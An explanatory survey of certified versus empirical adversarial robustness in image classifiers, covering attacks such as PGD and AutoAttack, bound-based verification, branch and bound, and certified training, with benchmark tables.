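# Proposals for closing the gap between certified and empirical robustness

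## What is the gap between certified and empirical robustness, and how large is it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, faint changes to the pixels in a photograph of a frog can make a model label it as a truck. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, and they are easy to construct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers typically rely on the same gradient computations used to train the model.

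An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried on it, usually because its designers trained the model on attacked inputs. A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the model's prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified models have so far been less accurate than empirically defended ones, or their proofs have covered fewer inputs. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) judge in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that this gap has severely limited the use of certified defences.

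### Attacks, proofs and the accuracy in between

Without limits, an attacker could simply replace the frog with a truck. A perturbation set supplies the limits: it contains all the changed versions of an input that the attacker may use. Most work on certification takes a ball in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest change to any one pixel value. For an image x and a radius ε, the set is

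{x′ : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε}.

Image files usually store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all the values at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change.

Most of the figures below come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Even at ε = 2/255, where each value has only five possible settings, the perturbation set of one image holds about 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,100 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

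Suppose the network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The lead of the correct class at x′, written m(x′), is its score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The network is robust at x if m*, the minimum of m over the perturbation set, is above zero. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds, but computing m* exactly is NP-complete for networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units, and the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network.

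An attack gives an upper bound on m*. If it finds a point in the set where the lead is negative, the network is not robust at x, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust there. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the network's loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Adversarial training runs this attack on each training image and trains the network on the attacked version.

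Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. The usual set is AutoAttack, whose fixed settings stop researchers from tuning the test to suit their defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two variants of PGD with different loss functions; FAB, which looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary; and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients.

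Measured robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method at 8/255 scores 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can also be too weak. One network on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% after evaluators adapted the attack to an unusual component in the network. Another entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a new attack can lower that bound.

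A verifier instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on m*. A positive bound proves that the network is robust at x, but a negative one is again inconclusive because the bound may be loose. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof covering the whole perturbation set. Certificates for wrong answers don't count because, as Cullen and colleagues remark, a classifier that always gives the same answer would be certified on every input but useless.

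For any one network and perturbation set, then,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The gap between certified and empirical robustness is the share of test inputs that the attacks failed to break and the verifier failed to prove safe. Some of these inputs may be safe, but with bounds too loose to prove it. Others may be vulnerable to an attack that nobody ran. A better verifier narrows the gap by raising certified robustness, and a better attack narrows it by lowering measured empirical robustness, though only the verifier adds guarantees.

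### Three ways to obtain a certificate

Bound-based verification follows the whole perturbation set through the network. The fastest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with a lower and an upper limit on each input value and computes the resulting limits for every neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches a guaranteed limit on the final lead. IBP ignores how neurons' values depend on each other, so its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. More careful methods give tighter limits but take longer. An incomplete verifier is fast but may return no answer, while a complete one settles every case given enough time. Complete verifiers typically use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each until it has proved all of them or found a counterexample. In practice a time limit stops the search, so even a complete verifier leaves some cases unresolved.

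Lipschitz bounds certify an image without following the set. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If every class score has a constant of at most L, a change of size ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise a rival by at most Lε, so the prediction cannot change if the correct class leads by more than 2Lε. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary pass through the network and a comparison. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a valid L for an ordinary network, but usually one too large to be useful, so designers build networks whose layers cannot magnify changes. Such certificates can be an order of magnitude faster to compute than those of randomized smoothing, according to Cullen and colleagues, but they restrict the architecture and often cover smaller distances.

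Randomized smoothing puts almost no condition on the network. It builds a new classifier around the old one, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the majority vote. A small change to the input barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If p₁ is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the prediction is constant within an ℓ2 radius of

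r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 99% and 1%, the certified radius is about 0.58, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The certificate belongs to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it, and it holds with high probability, since the vote shares are estimates from a sample.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that Lipschitz bounds and smoothing both work best in the ℓ2 norm. Most figures for bound-based methods use ℓ∞, so comparing them requires a conversion. If none of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image changes by more than ε, the squares of the changes add up to at most 3,072ε², and the Euclidean length of the change is at most ε√3072, or about 55.4ε. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 therefore fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius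 0.43, and the ball of radius 8/255 fits inside one of about 1.74. The smoothed classifier in the example, with a radius of 0.58, would cover the first but fall far short of the second. The conversion is also wasteful, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43 includes changes that move a single colour value by about 110 steps out of 255, and the certificate has to rule those out too. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is worse still, because the largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has a radius of only ε.

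### Splitting the gap in two

The gap is usually calculated by subtracting the certified accuracy of the best certifiable network from the accuracy under attack of the best empirically robust one. Because this compares two different networks, it combines two quantities. The verification gap is a single network's accuracy under attack minus its certified accuracy. The training gap is the accuracy under attack of an empirically robust network minus that of a network trained to be certifiable. These add up to the total gap but require different remedies. A tighter verifier can prove more about a finished network, but it cannot make that network classify more attacked images correctly.

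De Palma supplies the numbers needed to separate them. He trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, CNN-7. In each pair, he gave the "teacher" ordinary adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack. He gave the "student" certified training, which includes computed bounds on the network's outputs in the loss, and added a term to make it imitate the teacher's internal features.

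The teachers are empirically robust, but trying to verify them directly certifies few or no images on CIFAR-10. The teacher for ε = 2/255 scores 73.26% under AutoAttack and 1.2% certified, and the teacher for 8/255 scores 41.62% and 0.0%. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, with at most 600 seconds of computing for each, so 1.2% means six images. For most of the other 494, the bracket is too wide to show whether they are vulnerable. The result was better on TinyImageNet, a set of somewhat larger images in 200 classes, where the same procedure at 1/255 certified 17.4% for a teacher with 34.17% under attack. On ImageNet64, a version of the thousand-class ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it again certified none.

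The students behave quite differently. Averaged over six training runs, the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255 scores 70.62% under attack and 64.43% certified, this time on the full test set. At 8/255, the scores are 36.40% and 35.05%. The table compares these results with a second teacher-student experiment, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), which used the same architecture but trained the student to imitate the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal features.

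| Experiment | Data and ε | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Training gap | Verification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.26% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 2.64 | 6.19 |
| De Palma | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.62% | 36.40% | 35.05% | 5.22 | 1.35 |
| De Palma | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.17% | 32.30% | 27.61% | 1.87 | 4.69 |
| De Palma | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.34% | 18.35% | 14.12% | 6.99 | 4.23 |
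| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| Melis and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.02 | 2.95 |

In De Palma's CIFAR-10 results, the total gap is 8.83 points at 2/255, and verification accounts for 70% of it. At 8/255 the gap is 6.57 points, and training accounts for 79%. A perfect verifier would therefore close up to six points of the gap at the smaller radius but little more than one at the larger. Current proofs at 8/255 already capture almost all of the certified network's robustness, so further improvement requires a different network.

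The split between the training gap and the verification gap depends on the network and the dataset as well as the radius. At 2/255, the student network of Melis and colleagues is easier to verify than De Palma's but weaker under attack, and its training gap is slightly larger than its verification gap. On ImageNet64, the training gap is larger even at 1/255. The result that holds in both experiments is for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the verification gap is small and most of the shortfall lies in the network.

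Each training gap depends on a single teacher, and a slightly better or worse teacher would shift the gap by about a point. De Palma also chose his settings by their results on the test images, as is customary in this field. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several certified training methods on separate validation images and got consistently worse results, so the certified figures in the table probably overstate robustness somewhat.

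Clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs classified correctly, also falls, and neither gap includes this loss. De Palma's teacher model at 8/255 classifies 78.16% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and his student model 55.18%. This 23-point loss is over three times the robustness gap between them and would matter more to many users.

### The gap against the strongest empirical models

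CNN-7 is a small network, and a teacher with 41.62% accuracy under attack is far below the best result from adversarial training. The top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 on RobustBench scores 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which examines how robustness grows with model size and with the quantity and quality of the data. They trained a very large network (a WideResNet-94-16) with 300 million additional synthetic images.

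The ranking may understate the state of the art. Its 98 CIFAR-10 models for this perturbation set date from 2018 to 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy for a network that the ranking does not include.

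Replacing the teacher with the RobustBench leader increases the total gap at 8/255 from 6.57 points to 38.66. The student's verification gap is still 1.35 points, so the training gap is 37.31. About 5 of those points are the difference between De Palma's teacher and student, which have the same architecture but were trained differently. The remaining 32 are the difference between the small, adversarially trained teacher and a huge network with far more data and a better training recipe. Most of the total gap at this radius therefore comes from scale and technique, from which certified networks have not yet benefited to the same degree. It is uncertain whether they could, because bounds tend to loosen as networks get deeper.

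Using the best certified network instead of De Palma's student narrows the gap only a little. In his comparison of published results at 8/255, which leaves out models trained with additional generated data, the highest certified accuracy is 40.39%, from SortNet, a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound. That is within two points of his small teacher's accuracy under attack, but it is 33 points below the RobustBench leader and below even the 44.04% listed on RobustBench for an adversarially trained network from 2018. The 2018 network also classifies 87.14% of clean images correctly, compared with 54.84% for SortNet.

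Empirical robustness also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The certified networks lose several times as much.

RobustBench has no ranking at 2/255, so the comparison at this radius has to be partly inferred. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a larger network trained with a low-compute one-step method reaches 76.14% under AutoAttack at 2/255, 5.5 points above De Palma's student. Stronger models surely do better. Wu and colleagues trained a network against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and it scores 86.06% under AutoAttack against such changes. The ℓ∞ ball of 2/255 lies inside the ℓ2 ball of 0.5, so the network should keep roughly 86% or more at 2/255. The training gap at this radius is then 15 points or more, compared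 with a verification gap of about 6. Verification accounts for the larger part of the gap only when the comparison is limited to small networks.

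## Can tighter bounds certify the networks we already have?

A better verifier doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged. A good enough verifier could certify the adversarially trained networks that lead the rankings as they are. Tighter bounds can narrow only the verification gap, and how much they can narrow it depends heavily on how the network was trained.

### Why exact verification is hard

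A verifier tries to prove that m*, the smallest lead of the correct class anywhere in the perturbation set, is above zero. In practice, for each wrong class, it subtracts that class's score from the correct one's and minimises the difference over the set. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes nine of these minimisations, and all nine minima must be positive.

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron is either active, and outputs its input unchanged, or inactive, and outputs zero. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, which is easy to minimise. A neuron is unstable if its state can change within the perturbation set, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of states.

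Nobody knows how to avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, because ReLU networks can encode logical puzzles. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, turns random 3-SAT formulas into networks, as described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements about true-or-false variables to hold. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, one hidden neuron for each clause and two more for each variable. One output reaches 1 only when the inputs satisfy every clause, and the other becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. Finding a counterexample to the network's specification then amounts to solving the formula. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, a verifier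 that was fast on every ReLU network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Particular networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, noted that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to verify a single example on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, are this size. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about them, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs and far more neurons, so verifiers for them rely on bounds.

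### Bounding one small network

A network with one input and three neurons is enough to show how the bounds differ. Let

f(x) = 0.25 + relu(2x) + relu(−2x) − relu(x), for x between −1 and 1,

and treat f as the lead of the correct class. For positive x it equals 0.25 + x, and for negative x it equals 0.25 − 2x. Its true minimum is therefore 0.25, at x = 0, and the network is robust.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives relu(2x) and relu(−2x) a range from 0 to 2 each, and relu(x) a range from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound on f, it adds the smallest values of the first two to 0.25 and subtracts the largest value of the third, which gives 0.25 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −0.75. This bound is valid but useless. It combines relu(x) = 1, which requires x = 1, with relu(2x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0.

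The triangle relaxation keeps track of x. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these three lines enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's bent line. Replacing each unstable neuron by its triangle turns the minimisation into a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. In the example, the two neurons with a plus sign together contribute at least 2|x|, and relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. The minimum of 0.25 + 2|x| − (x + 1)/2 is −0.25, again at x = 0. This bound is 0.5 higher than IBP's but still doesn't prove robustness.

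Solving linear programs is slow, partly because the limits l and u for each hidden neuron require linear programs of their own. CROWN and its successors approximate the same relaxation with one line below each neuron and one line above it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the procedure, which works backwards from the output:

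1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a linear function that never exceeds the output.
3. Substitute the layer's weights to express this function in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the input is left.
4. Minimise the final expression, aᵀx + b, over the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum is aᵀx₀ + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

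The whole pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a GPU can run thousands in parallel. It preserves each neuron's linear dependence on the input, which IBP does not.

The upper line for an unstable neuron is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is αz, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid. In the example, with slopes α₁ and α₂ for relu(2x) and relu(−2x), the bound comes to

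−0.25 − |2α₁ − 2α₂ − 0.5|.

Setting both slopes to 0 gives a lower bound of −0.75, no better than IBP. Setting α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1 gives a looser bound of −2.75. With α₁ = 0.25 and α₂ = 0, the bound rises to −0.25 and matches the linear program. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, and its bound is valid whenever the search stops.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes lifts the bound above −0.25 in the example, and a similar limit holds in general. Salman and colleagues put the existing methods that relax a network one layer at a time into a single framework. They proved that none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the linear program with the tightest relaxation of each layer, which for ReLU networks is the triangle. This limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, also applies to the several verifiers that work with the dual problem.

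To test whether the barrier matters in practice, they solved the full linear programs for a range of small networks, using more than 22 CPU-years. One was an adversarially trained MNIST classifier of handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. At ε = 0.1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its accuracy under a PGD attack was 84.14%. A fast bounding method certified 28.66% of the test images. The full linear program certified 38.41%, leaving a verification gap of almost 46 points that no better choice of lines could have closed. An exact solver with an hour for each image raised the certified figure to 65.63%, so at least 27 of the 46 points were due to the relaxation and not to real vulnerability.

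The looseness has a simple source in the small example. Each triangle describes one neuron in isolation, but relu(2x) is always exactly twice relu(x). If the verifier knows this equation, it can replace relu(x) by half of relu(2x), and

f(x) = 0.25 + ½ relu(2x) + relu(−2x),

which is plainly at least 0.25. One constraint linking two neurons closes the whole gap. Multi-neuron relaxations search for constraints of this kind, usually inequalities over small groups of neurons. Their difficulty is cost, since a layer of 1,000 neurons already contains about half a million pairs, and most of them contribute nothing to a given proof.

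A method can also pass the barrier while relaxing one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) treats a neuron's output as a function of all the values from the previous layer, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. A fast algorithm built on this tighter relaxation outperformed the best possible method limited by the barrier on a standard set of verification problems. The new relaxation would not help in the example, because every neuron there has a single input and the triangle is already the tightest description.

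Verifiers that bound each coordinate separately lose additional tightness on ℓ2 perturbations, because they effectively replace the ball with the box around it. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can describe how coordinates vary together, to derive tighter linear bounds for ordinary bound propagation. For a network with one neuron and perturbations centred on zero, the resulting bound can be up to √n times tighter. The method ran on models with over two million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which are too large for conventional semidefinite verifiers. Its advantage is specific to the ℓ2 norm, so it does not narrow the ℓ∞ gaps in the previous section.

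### Branch and bound

Branching avoids the barrier by removing the unstable neurons that make relaxation necessary. If the verifier splits the example at x = 0, all three neurons become stable in each half. Then f equals 0.25 + x on the right and 0.25 − 2x on the left, so its minimum is 0.25 in both halves, which completes the proof.

Splitting the input range is impractical with 3,072 input values, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split on neurons. They pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive. Neither needs a triangle for that neuron, so both bounds tend to improve. The verifier discards every subproblem with a positive bound and splits the others again. Once it has split every unstable neuron, each remaining subproblem is linear and can be solved exactly, which makes the method complete. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN,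 first runs an attack to look for an easy counterexample, then tries α-CROWN without splitting, and starts branching only if both fail. The β stands for extra multipliers that incorporate the splits into bound propagation, so the tool doesn't need a linear-programming solver for this step.

The order of the splits matters a great deal. Splitting the example at x = 0.5 proves the right-hand part but leaves a triangle bound of −0.08 on the left, so the search has to continue. The usual heuristic, filtered smart branching, shortlists neurons using a score that is quick to compute, tries splitting each one and keeps the split that improves the bound most. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extended the trial to two levels of splits, but only in the first few rounds, because a bad decision there is duplicated throughout the tree.

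In α,β-CROWN, lookahead reduced the average time on solved problems by 4% to 22% across six sets of image-classification problems, but raised the number solved only from 617 to 619 out of 1,072. The gains were larger in Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors. On one benchmark there, lookahead solved 47 problems and a standard heuristic solved 30. Other researchers have trained graph neural networks to choose the splits. Davis and colleagues point out that these networks must be trained in advance and may work poorly on problems unlike the training examples, though they could still supply the shortlist for a lookahead search.

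### Reusing what the search has already proved

Ordinary branch and bound forgets a subproblem as soon as it has proved it. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, developed a method called BICCOS that reuses the result. Suppose the verifier has assumed that neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive and has obtained a positive bound. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If z is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, this means

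z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

An inequality like this is a cutting plane, or cut. It tightens the relaxation, in which z can take fractional values, without removing any possible counterexample. Without the cut, the relaxed problem might set both z₁ and z₃ to 0.3, which corresponds to no real state of the network. Because the cut links several neurons, it can also give tighter bounds than the convex relaxation barrier allows.

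The raw cuts are of little use in the tree that produced them. If the first split was on neuron 1, every subproblem on the other side already has z₁ = 1 and so satisfies the inequality. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the assumptions that contributed least to the bound and repeating the calculation. If assuming that neuron 3 is inactive is enough by itself, the cut becomes z₃ = 1, which fixes that neuron in every remaining subproblem. BICCOS also starts several shallow search trees with different first splits, so that a cut from one can help in another, and then continues with the most promising tree.

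Earlier verifiers took their cuts from general-purpose integer-programming solvers, which couldn't handle the larger image classifiers. The table shows how many problems each method proved on four competition benchmarks. The last column gives the maximum number any sound verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | Branch and bound (β-CROWN) | With cuts from a solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
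| OVAL21 (2022) | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (2022) | 70 | 69 | 72 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet (2024) | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

Across the four benchmarks, plain branch and bound left 105 potentially provable problems unproved, and BICCOS proved 19 (18%) of them. Some of the other 86 may have counterexamples that no attack has found.

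The limits l and u for hidden neurons determine how large the triangles are, but recomputing them after every split is slow, so verifiers usually compute them once and keep them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the input box using linear inequalities already produced by bound propagation, then updates the limits over the smaller box with little computation.

In the small example, the slopes α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 give the lower line −0.25 + 1.5x. Its minimum of −1.75 is too low to prove safety over the whole range, but the line is positive wherever x is above 1/6, so that part is already safe and the verifier can clip the range to [−1, 1/6]. Over this range relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/7, and the triangle bound becomes 0.25 − 1/7, or about 0.107. This is positive, so the proof needs no splits.

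For a single inequality, a short formula gives the tightest new box, even for an image with thousands of dimensions. On one network with three hidden layers, updating the limits this way took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass. A more precise variant uses the inequalities to improve each neuron's limits directly. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%. The α,β-CROWN team added clipping to the version that won the 2025 competition. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this cut the running time by over half on a set of stability proofs for controllers.

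### What the best verifiers can prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition tested 13 tools on 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. Vibecheck was a new tool that two developers built in about two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, which suggests that the techniques behind the top tools are no longer hard to reproduce.

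The table below covers four of the benchmarks on the robustness of image classifiers. The first three contain networks trained with certification in mind, while the vision transformers in the fourth had mainly adversarial training.

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by Vibecheck | Proved by NeuralSAT | Counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN | Left open by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
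| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 22 | 16 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 125 | 104 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 139 | 139 | 100 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 63 | 0 | 77 |

These percentages aren't certified accuracies, because each benchmark's organisers chose difficult cases. For CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and the vision transformers, they removed images that a basic CROWN-style bound could already certify. The SuperSimple entry gives an idea of what branching adds. It runs an attack and then α-CROWN, with no splitting, and it proved none of the 460 problems in the first three benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN proved 293.

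ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but this result needs caution. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because its designers removed most images with known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly declared every problem safe would probably lose no points. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems, so 123 proofs is a safer figure for the state of the art. Those proofs cover only very small transformers, with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, at a radius of 1/255.

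The certified-training benchmark also comes with data on how much a perfect verifier could add to certified accuracy. Its designer trained six networks with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. Each network's true robust accuracy is at least its certified accuracy, and higher by at most the share of its runs that timed out.

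| Network | Data and ε | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| CNN-7 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
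| Wide CNN-7 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, which agrees with the small verification gaps in the teacher-student experiments. At 2/255, it could raise it much more and might change which network looks best. The wide network currently has lower certified accuracy, but it is more accurate on clean images and may also be more robust. Researchers who choose designs by certified accuracy could be rejecting good networks because their verifier is too slow.

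### Why adversarially trained networks are harder

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on several adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, allowing 200 seconds per image. The table uses the benchmark's names for the networks, in which "Adv" marks adversarial training and CNN-A and CNN-B are two convolutional designs.

| Network | Certified by β-CROWN | Certified by BICCOS | Upper limit | Remaining gap |
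|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% | 10.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% | 1.5 |

Adversarial training therefore doesn't rule out certification. On three of the four networks, BICCOS came within 1.5 points of the upper limit, and on CNN-B-Adv it closed 7 points of β-CROWN's 17.5-point gap. But these networks are much less robust than the best adversarially trained ones. De Palma's CNN-7 teacher, which is more robust under attack at the same radius, has a verification gap of 72 points, and differences between the verifiers could hardly explain that.

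Salman and colleagues applied the same verifiers to networks with the same architecture, so their comparison isolates the effect of training. They tested both the adversarially trained MNIST network and one trained with computed bounds in its loss, a method the next section explains.

| MNIST network, ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy | Under PGD attack | Certified by a fast bound | Certified by the full linear program | Certified by the exact solver |
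|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 96.67% | 84.14% | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% |
| Training with bounds | 95.91% | 86.61% | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% |

The two networks are about equally accurate and equally hard to attack, but the fast bound certifies 53 points more on the network trained with bounds. The exact solver finished every image for that network within the hour but ran out of time on many images for the adversarially trained one. The difference must come from the weights, because neither the architecture nor the verifier can account for it.

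The likely explanation is that adversarial training lowers the loss only at the inputs the attack finds, and nothing in it discourages unstable neurons or weights that make the bounds loose. Two networks can have the same lead at every point in the perturbation set, yet a verifier may need very different numbers of splits to prove it. Training with bounds penalises the looseness directly, so verifying the finished network tends to take only a few splits, if any.

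Faster verifiers help little when a network has many unstable neurons, because in the worst case each additional split doubles the number of subproblems. A 96% reduction makes the search 25 times smaller, which in a full binary tree allows fewer than five more levels of splits. That can be enough for an image whose bound is just below zero, as is common in networks trained for certification, but not for one that needs hundreds of splits. Depth adds to the problem because loose limits in one layer enlarge the triangles in the next. The empirical leader at 8/255 is an adversarially trained WideResNet with 94 layers, and current bounds fail at that kind of depth.

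## Can training make networks easier to certify without losing accuracy?

Certified training puts computed bounds into the loss, so gradient descent makes the network easier to verify while fitting it to the data. The first networks trained this way were easy to certify but much less accurate than adversarially trained ones. Later methods recovered much of the lost accuracy by giving the bounds less weight. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they roughly halved the total gap to a small adversarially trained network. At 8/255, they raised clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy.

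### Training on interval bounds

Let mᵢ be the lead of the correct class over wrong class i. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), which is small when every lead is large. Robust training should minimise the worst-case loss L*, the highest value that this loss reaches anywhere in the perturbation set. Computing L* is as hard as exact verification, so training methods approximate it. Let aᵢ be the lead over class i at a point found by an attack, and bᵢ the lower bound on that lead from interval bound propagation (IBP). Then

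L_adv = ln(1 + Σ exp(−aᵢ)), L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(−bᵢ)), and L_adv ≤ L* ≤ L_IBP.

Adversarial training minimises L_adv, and IBP training minimises L_IBP.

IBP describes the possible values at each layer by a centre c and a radius r. A layer with weights W and bias d turns them into a centre Wc + d and a radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU acts on the two ends of each interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Training usually starts with a perturbation radius of zero and raises it gradually to ε, which keeps the early bounds from dominating the loss.

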